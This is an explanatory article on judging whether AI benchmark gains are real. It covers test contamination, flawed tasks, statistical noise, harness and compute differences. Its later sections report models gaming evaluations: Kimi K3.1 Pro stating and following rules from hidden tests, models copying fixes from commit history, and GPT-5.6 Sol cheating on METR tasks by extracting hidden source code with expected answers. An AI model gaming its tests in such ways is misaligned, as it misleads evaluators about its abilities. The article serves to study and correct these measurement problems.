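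The small gaps of the best models are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations: the developers filtered the training data more carefully, or the models reason well enough to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. They lean towards the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for Mistral to have filtered the data for only that model. High scores also limit how large a gap can be. A model that solves 95% of fresh problems can't have a gap above 5 points even if it has memorised the entire public test. On an easy test, a small gap therefore shows that contamination didn't matter much for the score, but is almost no evidence of whether it happened.

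Memorisation also explains only some of the gaps that did appear. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the GSM8K test problems, and found that models more likely to do so tended to have larger drops on GSM1k. The squared rank correlation was 0.36, which means the two rankings share roughly a third of their variation. In their conference slides, they conclude that overfitting may also have come about "through other indirect means". Training on problems written to resemble GSM8K would be one example.

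The overfitted models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2's accuracy was 6% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, but it solved more than half of GSM1k, about as well as a model with over 25 times as many parameters. Contamination inflated its GSM8k score, but a forecaster would have been wrong to ignore that score entirely.

### Shared and held-out problems in FrontierMath

FrontierMath allows the same comparison without a new test, because some of its problems were shared with OpenAI and others were held out. If OpenAI's models trained on the shared problems, they should do better on those than on the held-out ones.

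GPT-5.2 Pro did worse on the shared FrontierMath Tier 4 problems than on the held-out ones. It solved 5 of the 28 shared problems and 10 of the 20 held-out ones, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI later published the same split for GPT-5.4 Pro.

| | Shared with OpenAI | Held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% | −32 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% | −30 points |
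| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% | +10 points |

Epoch AI reads the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting". That is right as worded, but a test this small could hardly have found any. The standard error of the difference between two shares, for a model that solves a share p of the problems, is

√(p(1 − p)(1/28 + 1/20))

which is 14.6 points at p = 50%. To have a four-in-five chance of passing the usual 5% threshold for significance, the true gap has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 41 points. At p = 30% it has to be 38 points. Training on the shared problems could add 20 points to OpenAI's score on them and would probably go unnoticed. Tiers 1–3 are better, with 237 problems on one side and 53 on the other, but even there the comparison reliably detects only gaps of about 21 points. GPT-5.4 Pro's 10-point advantage on the shared part of those tiers could be chance,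 overfitting or a difference in difficulty.

The two parts of Tier 4 are probably not equally hard for these models. If they were, a split at least as uneven as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur only about 3% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The older GPT-5 Pro leaned the same way. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, five of the eight problems it solved in two runs were held-out ones, although these make up only 20 of the 48. The three results are not independent, because the models tend to solve the same problems. If the held-out part is easier, that difference could hide some overfitting on the shared part. All these runs predate the large correction of June 2026, so flawed problems could have the same effect if more of them are in the shared part.

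Comparing the two releases avoids this problem, because the difference in difficulty is roughly the same for both. From GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro, the shared score rose by 7 points and the held-out score by 5, so the gap grew by 2 points. The newer model solved two more shared problems and one more held-out problem, which shows no sign of inflation but is a weak test because the numbers are so small. A better check would compare scores on the same two parts for models from Google or Anthropic. Those companies have neither part, so any gap in their scores must come from difficulty or luck.

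### Familiar tasks with small changes

Testers can also change a public task so that its original solution is no longer correct, then check whether the model solves the new version. A model that has memorized the original solution will tend to produce it anyway.

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, does this to 89 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a test of coding agents (models that work through a programming job on their own). According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch and never merged them into the projects they concern. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code, such as by requiring lowercase filenames, and adjusts the reference solutions and tests to match. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, repeated the comparison with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% on the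 original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

Qin and colleagues say these drops suggest overfitting to specific benchmarks, but an altered task can also be harder than the original. Even someone who has never seen the original can easily overlook an unusual requirement, just as a careful programmer may type a capital letter out of habit. The new tests may also contain new mistakes, and they have been in use for less time than the originals.

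If the changes made the tasks harder by the same amount for everyone, both models would lose the same log-odds. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 0.63 and Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 0.89. Had Kimi lost only as much as DeepSeek, it would have scored 73% on the altered tasks instead of 68%. So about 5 points of its drop are specific to Kimi, which could easily be luck on 89 tasks. The rest of Kimi's drop and all of DeepSeek's could be added difficulty, shared overfitting, or both.

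A model whose training ended before DeepSWE came out can't have learned its tasks, so its drop in score from DeepSWE to MaxxBench would measure the added difficulty. A larger drop in a newer model would point to overfitting. People could also attempt both versions to compare their difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues had them do for GSM1k.

### Models that recite the test

All the evidence so far compares scores, and differences in test difficulty can always explain part of the gap. A model reproducing test items that were not in its prompt is more direct evidence of contamination.

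Qin and colleagues did this with base models, which have had their initial training on text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. A base model continues with more questions in the same format, and some of these were the next questions in the test.

Under their strict matching rule, an item counts as leaked only if the model writes out the whole question, all its options or context, and the reference answer together, differing only in capitalization and spacing. For a programming problem, it must reproduce the reference solution exactly, and a different program that works doesn't count. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced one problem from HumanEval, a programming test, including the original's misspelling "examble", which it could not have arrived at by reasoning.

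The share of items leaked varied widely among the four models across 20 benchmarks. On HumanEval, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96.3% of the problems, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base 73.8%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1% and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%. ERNIE also leaked 85.4% of OpenBookQA (a set of school science questions), 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of the main GPQA set. DeepSeek and Hy3 leaked no complete item from OpenBookQA or GPQA.

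The rule produces some false positives. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, and a model that sees one of a pair can often write the other. The rule flagged 13% to 14% of the benchmark as leaked for all four models, which Qin and colleagues don't count as evidence of contamination. False negatives are probably more common. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests, but the rule flagged only 6.1% of it for ERNIE because a match requires that benchmark's own reference text. The rule can therefore miss problems that a model has learned well.

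To see what the leaks are worth, Qin and colleagues rescored every model with its leaked items marked wrong.

| Average over 20 benchmarks | Ordinary score | Leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Rescoring moves ERNIE from first to last, but the new score is too low as an estimate of ability because it counts every leaked item as one the model would have failed without the leak. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91% to 17%, and it is implausible that a 2026 model can solve only a sixth of the problems in a school arithmetic test. If the probe caught every leak, ERNIE's clean average is between 68.6 and 85.2, a range that includes the other three models' scores. The rescoring therefore shows that ERNIE's lead is unreliable, but not that ERNIE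 is the weakest of the four.

The published leakage rates and scores imply that ERNIE got about 86% of the GSM8K items it did not recite right, against 92% of those it did. On OpenBookQA the figures are 97% and 99%. Taken at face value, these differences mean the leak added only a few points. But a model that recites four fifths of a test has very likely seen the rest too, so the unrecited items are not a clean sample. Testing ERNIE on fresh problems such as GSM1k's would be more informative if those were not in its training data. They may have been, because Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025.

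### Hidden rules in Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Something similar seems to have happened in the later stages of training, where developers teach models to carry out tasks. The evidence covers two successive releases from one developer.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives an agent a command-line task and checks the result with hidden tests. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research looked for attempts in which the model stated a rule from the hidden tests as if it were one of its instructions. Qin and colleagues report that Schaeffer and Räuker found this in 23.3% of Kimi K3.1's attempts and in none by its predecessor, K3. K3.1 followed the rule even when the task file contradicted it. The report came out in November 2026 and has not been peer reviewed.

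Qin and colleagues repeated the test with one attempt per task:

| Tasks with a stated hidden rule | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 1 of 63 | 9 of 63 |
| When asked to list its instructions | 6 of 66 | 34 of 66 |

The second setting started the model's reasoning with a prompt to list the instructions it had received. This can encourage the model to make up instructions, so the figures from when it was solving tasks deserve more weight. The increase in those figures, from 1 task to 9, is unlikely to be due to chance.

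Some of the matches may be good guesses. One task is to harmonise a tune in the style of a Bach chorale, and K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions mention none. Harmony textbooks also give such ranges, so a model could pick suitable ones without having seen the test. In another task, K3.1 Pro considered an extra step in a calculation and thought there was a physical reason for it, but left it out because of a prohibition that was not in its instructions. Its answer passed. This is harder to explain by general knowledge. However, an automatic judge counted the matches, and Qin and colleagues call them candidates.

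Nobody outside Moonshot AI knows how the rules could have got into the training data. Terminal-Bench's makers removed two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions were public, so material about the tasks does circulate.

None of this shows how much of K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 is real. The 9 tasks are 14% of those tested, and K3.1 Pro might have passed some of them anyway. It might also have used rules on other tasks without stating them. It would help to compare both releases on the original DeepSWE tasks and on MaxxBench's altered ones, as described at the start of this section. Qin and colleagues ran that test on K3.1 Pro but not on K3.

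### SWE-bench Verified: remembered fixes and flawed tests

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of AI programming it had published in August 2024. Developers commonly cited the benchmark when they released new models. It has 500 tasks from real Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the unfixed code, then writes a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. The bug reports, the code and the original fixes are on the public web.

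OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) contains two separate findings, one about memory and one about the tests.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach as it went. All three questioned models could reproduce original fixes or exact wording for certain tasks. Gemini gave details of the bug report and the fix from the task's ID alone. GPT-5 could see the solutions, so OpenAI used a second model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. This is good evidence that models from three developers had been exposed to some of the tasks. OpenAI did not report what share of the tasks each model had memorized, so the results can't be used to estimate how much exposure inflated the scores.

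OpenAI also found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One task, for example, requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't requested in the report, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

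OpenAI picked these tasks because models had trouble with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied it to the whole. The flawed tasks number 82, or about 16% of the 500. If nobody could pass those without inside knowledge, an honest solver could reach at most 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before, so the error floor may have caused much of the apparent slowdown.

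A score above such a ceiling suggests that the model may have remembered some solutions, but does not prove it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. They were worth 6 percentage points, as much as the record on the test had risen in half a year. On one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the bug report doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django, the project in question, had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. But a programmer who knew the later versions of Django could have made the same guess. Tasks with serious flaws are also not always impossible. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so o3 may have solved some of them occasionally.

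OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but the company's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final call, put the share at 27.4% of the 731 public tasks. Five software developers put it at 34.1%. The highest possible score should therefore be between 66% and 73%, yet the top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

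At least 7 points of that score came from tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered broken. Some of these tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete solutions pass, which raises scores. On others, a model may have guessed what the hidden test required. Some models also found the answer during the test. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because models were copying the correct fix from the project's commit history, the record of past changes that came with the code. Such copying inflates a score even without contamination in training. A score above the ceiling doesn't identify the cause by itself, but it is a reason to read the transcripts of the tasks the model shouldn't have passed.

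The Decoder points out that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, so a leading company such as OpenAI may gain from retiring it. A purely tactical motive is less likely because OpenAI published examples of its own model's recall and later withdrew its support for the replacement benchmark too. But OpenAI published no comparison of the models on fresh tasks, so its evidence doesn't fully support its claim that progress on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflects exposure to the benchmark.

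Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score would be the most useful for fitting a trend. Rescoring old and new releases on the 418 SWE-bench Verified tasks without a known flaw would remove most of the error floor, but not the contamination.

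### What detection tests miss

Many claims about contamination rely on a simple probe that gives a model the first part of a test question and checks whether it can complete the rest word for word. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, November 2026) measured how often this probe is wrong, using seven open models and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

The probe can flag a problem just because its ending is easy to guess. It flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the problems when 8 words or fewer were left to complete, but on 5.5% when 25 or more were left. Anand also ran the probe on problems from the AIME mathematics competitions of 2025 and 2026. The 2026 contest took place after all seven models had come out, so none of them could have memorised it. Given 80% of the question, the models still completed 6.2% of the 2026 problems exactly. Such problems often end in a phrase like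 "Find m+n", and that phrase was all the models had to supply. When they were given 60% of the question or less, there were no exact completions.

The probe can also miss contamination. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which in earlier research completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of each. The later model completes 2.6%. The extra training seems to have removed the ability to recite the problems, but any accuracy gained from exposure to them may remain. Anand treats this result as consistent with missed contamination but not as proof of it, since nobody has shown that any such gain carried over.

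Some of these errors are avoidable. Anand recommends giving the model at most 60% of a question, leaving at least 15 words for it to complete, preferring exact matches, and comparing each model with models from other families on the same question. If they all complete it, the ending was probably predictable. This comparison removed most flags for six of the seven models, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still completed 11.4% of the problems in a way the others did not. A clean result remains weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. This matters when comparing releases because a developer can change its later training in a way that hides recitation, making the newer release look cleaner than the older one even though both have the same contamination.

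### How much exposure it takes

Finding test items in the training data doesn't show how far off the score is. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied the size of this error by training small models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that models trained on up to about 10 copies of the test problems scored hardly better than clean models. At around 100 copies, accuracy rose sharply towards the maximum. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, which showed that the gain was all memorisation.

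The test set is about 1.4 million tokens and the largest model trained on roughly 7 billion, so a hundred copies made up about 2% of its training data, which is a lot. A stray web page containing the test would be a tiny fraction of the data in a frontier model's first stage of training. Later stages use far less data, so a leak there could easily make up a larger share. This may be one reason the signs of hidden-test recall in Kimi K3.1 Pro are worrying even though the leak, if there was one, may have been small.

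The results don't transfer directly to the models people use. The largest model tested had 344 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than some current models, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gain more from the same number of copies. But further training on fresh text diluted the effect, and did so faster in the larger of the models given that training. The small models also couldn't solve MATH problems at all without having seen them, whereas a model that can already solve most of a test has much less to gain from memorising it.

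Their experiment also suggests a simple check. Language models choose each word with some randomness, which testers can adjust. Raising it from zero to the ordinary setting of 1 roughly halved the scores of the models with 10 copies or fewer, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. This is because one wrong word can derail the recitation of a long solution. If raising the randomness lowers a new release's score much more than its predecessor's, the new release probably relies more on memory. Nobody seems to have shown that this works on large models, where the effect may be weaker.

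### Practice without leakage

A developer can also raise a model's score without training it on any test item. It can train the model on similar problems, as may have happened with ARC-AGI, or on the expected answer format, or it can work out what the grader rewards. Qin and colleagues call this benchmaxxing, to distinguish it from leakage.

A replica of a benchmark doesn't detect training on similar problems. GSM1k copies the style of GSM8K as closely as possible, so a model trained heavily on school word problems will do well on both, and the effect of that training will count as real improvement. The gain on fresh items can therefore overstate progress even when the replica is perfectly matched and none of it has leaked. This training also distorts comparisons between releases, because if only the newer model received it, some of the difference in scores is due to that.

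The reply is that practice is how anyone learns. A model that can solve new word problems after working through thousands of others has acquired a skill, and it makes little sense to subtract that skill from measured progress. Schaeffer and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained the contaminated models further on MATH's official practice problems, which are separate from the test. In 14 of 17 conditions, the models became better at predicting the reference solutions to problems with changed numbers. Predicting a solution better is not the same as solving the problem, but the models did learn something that carried over to problems they had not seen.

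Whether gains from practising a type of problem count as real improvement depends on what the score is for. A company that wants school word problems solved should be happy with a model that has practised them. A forecaster should be more careful, because practice can produce a jump that doesn't repeat. The first release trained on a test's format may gain 10 points from that training, while the next release, trained the same way, gains nothing more from it. Extrapolating from the first jump will therefore overestimate later progress.

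Where the models have open weights, testers can train both releases on the same set of problems, similar to those in the test, before comparing them. In the invented example at the start, the older release scored 66% on the replica and the newer one 74%. Suppose they score 72% and 75% after this training. Most of the 8-point lead would then have come from preparation, and 3 points would remain that the training didn't remove. Outsiders can't do this with closed models unless the developer lets them train both releases, so they have to use tests that differ more from the public one, such as altered tasks.

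## When is one release measurably better than the last?

Even on tasks that no model has seen, a new release can outscore the old one by luck, or because the testers gave it more time, better software or an easier version of the test. For example, the old release might solve 80% of 500 tasks and the new one 83%.

### Could it be luck?

If a model solves a share a of n tasks, the standard error of its accuracy is

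SE = √(a(1 − a)/n)

This is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy the model would have on an endless supply of similar tasks. It is 1.79 points at 80% and 1.68 points at 83%. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(1.79² + 1.68²) = 2.45 points

The gain of 3 points is 1.2 times its standard error of 2.45 points. By convention, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone produces one that large only 5% of the time. This gain is therefore not significant. Its 95% interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 2.45, or −1.8 to 7.8 points, so the new release could be slightly worse.

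But both releases attempted the same tasks, so their scores are not independent. Most tasks are easy for both or hard for both, and these cancel out in the difference. Suppose the new release solves 35 tasks that the old one failed, and fails 20 that the old one solved. The net gain is 15 tasks, which is the same 3 points. With b newly solved tasks and c newly failed ones, the standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(55 − 0.45) / 500 = 1.48 points

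The gain is now 2.0 standard errors, with an interval from 0.1 to 5.9 points. This result is borderline, because if each of the 55 changed tasks were equally likely to improve or worsen, a split at least as uneven as 35 to 20 would occur about 6% of the time.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain in precision from pairing "free" because it needs no extra runs, but pairing does require each release's result on each task. When only the totals are public, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models: on most tests, the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as that of one model's accuracy. Here that would be 1.8 points, which makes the gain 1.7 standard errors.

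The halving time is much less certain than the gain. The old release failed F1 = 100 tasks and the new one F2 = 85. The halving-time formula uses ln(e1/e2), which is 0.163 here, and its standard error is roughly

√((b + c)/(F1 × F2)) = √(55/8,500) = 0.080

If the releases came out six months apart, the halving time is 26 months, but the 95% interval runs from 13 months to about 70 years.

### Tasks that come in groups

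These formulas assume that every task is an independent draw. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Miller therefore recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how closely scores within a group agree. For Anthropic models on DROP, the clustered standard error was 3 times the ordinary one, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one.

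The same correction applies to the difference between two releases. Coding tests often take many tasks from one software project. A release that has learned that project's conventions may solve a dozen more of its tasks, and those gains should count as a single improvement.

### Running the same model again

A model's output is partly random, so it can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this affects scores on SWE-bench Verified. They ran all twelve combinations of three open-weight models, two harnesses and two randomness settings ten times each on all 500 tasks. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview, for example, scored between 28.8% and 32.4% in one harness with nothing changed between runs.

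Small differences early in an attempt can grow. In two attempts at a task from the Django project, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then, in one attempt, it wrote "Let me search", searched a single file, and put its code in the wrong place. In the other, it wrote "Let me check", searched the whole directory, and solved the task.

Both attempts set randomness to zero, which in theory makes a model repeat itself exactly. In practice, rounding and the way servers group requests still cause differences, and the scores varied no less at zero than at the usual settings. DeepSWE-preview's average also fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in that harness, so the testers would have been measuring a worse version of the model. Miller also advises against lowering the randomness, because it can turn some of the variation between runs into variation between questions, which repeated runs can't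 average out. For example, a model with a 60% chance of answering one question correctly and a 40% chance on another may then always get the first right and the second wrong.

The best model in this experiment solved about 64% of the tasks, so the results may not carry over to stronger models. When a model solves nearly every task, fewer outcomes are uncertain, so its total score probably varies less.

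Chance alone can produce a large apparent gain on a single task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two agent configurations in which one task seemed to improve by 0.300. In repeat runs, both configurations scored 0.800 every time, and the overall difference shrank to 0.0035, with an interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074.

Luck can also hide a real improvement. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Over 156 runs with each model, GLM-5.3 beat the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash by an average of 0.0091, or 7 standard errors from zero. Yet that gap was smaller than the typical variation between identical runs, and comparing one run of each would have favoured the smaller model 28% of the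 time.

### How many runs and how many tasks?

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median level of variation they observed, testers need about 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point one. These numbers apply only to the 500 tasks in the test. Wang points out that repeated runs measure the luck in how a model answers, but not the luck in which questions the test contains. If one model always gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another always gets 52, repeating the test won't change their scores, but another 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

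Miller's formula for the smallest gain that a test can reliably detect includes both kinds of luck:

detectable gain = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K)/n)

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the true gap between the releases, σ₁² and σ₂² are the run-to-run variances of each release's score on a given question, and K is the number of runs of each release. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of a significant result. In Miller's example, with 198 questions and plausible but invented variances, the smallest detectable gain is 13.2 points with one run of each model and 7.5 with ten. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6, because more runs do not reduce ω².

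Averaging several runs is still worthwhile, because Wang found that when two models are compared task by task (paired), variation between runs usually contributes more to the standard error than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between typical models is 11 points with one run each and no pairing, but 2 to 4 points with pairing and enough runs. Averaging helps more when the models are closely related. For two models trained from the same starting model, variation between runs contributed six times as much to the standard error as the choice of questions did.

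With only one run of each release, the number of tasks needed to detect a gain depends on how often the two releases' results differ. If they differ on a share d of the tasks and the true gain is g, testers need about 7.85 × (d − g²)/g² tasks for a four-in-five chance of detecting the gain.

| True gain | Tasks needed if results differ on 10% | Tasks needed if results differ on 20% |
|---|---|---|
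| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,700 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 |

The releases at the start of this section had different results on 11% of 500 tasks. If the true gain is 3 points, a comparison of that size has only about an even chance of detecting it. Many current tests are far smaller. FrontierMath Tier 4 has 41 private problems. Even if a new release solves every problem the old one solved, it has to solve at least six more, a gain of 15 points, for the result to be significant.

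### The harness

More tasks and runs don't help if something other than the model has changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, published on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other. (Scores on this test depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so they are not plain accuracies.)

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets long. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but with both harnesses at the highest setting, Astra still scored 36 points lower in the Standard harness (62.7%) than in the Provider Adapter (98.6%). With reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. Astra also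 cost less to run in the Provider Adapter at every setting.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, a gain of 3.0 in log-odds over GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing across harnesses gives a gain of 9.4, so most of the apparent progress came from the change of harness.

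Testers can give every release the same harness or give each release the one that suits it best. ARC Prize designed its Standard harness for comparisons between developers, and it believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve its games with that harness. The Center for AI Safety also runs all models in a uniform setup in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for using the settings in the company's own products. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, but ARC Prize's official harness discarded that reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of dropping messages, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

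A fixed harness can therefore understate the ability of a new model that depends on features the harness lacks. It may also understate progress. Better memory handling raised Sol's score by 1.4 in log-odds and Astra's by 3.7, so a harness without it lowers Astra's score more. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI tested Sol on the public games with its own harness, while ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private ones, and near 100% a small change in score produces a large change in log-odds.

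Using each model's best harness mixes progress in the model with progress in the software around it. Strands Agents, which makes such software, claims 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the older Claude Opus 5, against 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The figure is the vendor's own and presumably covers the public games, but if it is even roughly right, an older model could have reached Astra's level with better software. Best-harness scores also depend on tuning effort, and developers usually put more into their newest model.

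How much one model outperforms another can also depend on the agent used to run them. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, the larger model's advantage was more than twice as large with the agent pi as with the two others, but this difference was not clear on flights from a later year. Epoch AI accordingly lists Terminal-Bench scores by combination of model and agent.

To forecast what customers will be able to do, it is better to test each release in its best widely available harness. To measure how much of the progress comes from the models themselves, testers should run both releases in both harnesses. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of score, and a trend line should use only one kind.

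### Compute and test version

When OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, it reported a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, according to The Decoder. The company released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI's own test put the score at around 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

Epoch AI suggests in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI's score may differ from its own because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, let the model compute for longer, or used a different set of problems. An earlier version of the benchmark had 180 problems, while Epoch AI tested on 290. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the gap is about 4 standard errors with that many problems.

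The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version, said in a statement carried by Business Ghana that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every released version used less compute than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for practical use and speed.

Compute alone could account for much of the gap. On ARC-AGI-1, the December version scored 75.7% within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, according to François Chollet of ARC Prize, quoted in Willison (2024). The difference is 0.8 in log-odds, compared with 1.1 between the two FrontierMath scores. But the effect of compute may differ between tests, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate the causes. A series should list the December preview and the April release as different models, and should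 not compare the 25.2% with Epoch AI's scores.

Budgets can also change within one tester's series. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's token budget tenfold because models were running out of tokens more often, but it re-ran only some recent, high-performing models. Older models that needed more tokens therefore stayed at a disadvantage, which makes progress look faster. Technical failures can have the same effect when they lower an older model's score. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4, 8 of the 48 attempts had connection errors, most of which probably counted as wrong answers. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%.

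A coding agent's score also depends on the memory and processing power available to it. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different limits on memory and processors. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the recommended limits strictly enforced. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. Beyond that, the model could use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups match.

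Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to set resource limits, repaired some tasks and dropped those that had become too easy. Changes like these improve a test, but they make new scores incomparable with old ones. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and repaired them for version 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, while their ranking barely changed. Either version can therefore show which release is better, but a new model's 2.1 score can be 12 points higher than an old model's 2.0 score without any progress.

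### Runs that break the rules

METR, a research organisation, measures time horizons, the length of task in skilled-human time that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

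| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that under METR's usual rule, which does not count cheating as success, Sol's time horizon is about level with that of Claude Opus 4.6 and shorter than that of Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, Sol's horizon is 24 times as long and far exceeds both.

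Each rule has a bias. Counting cheating as failure understates ability if the model could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

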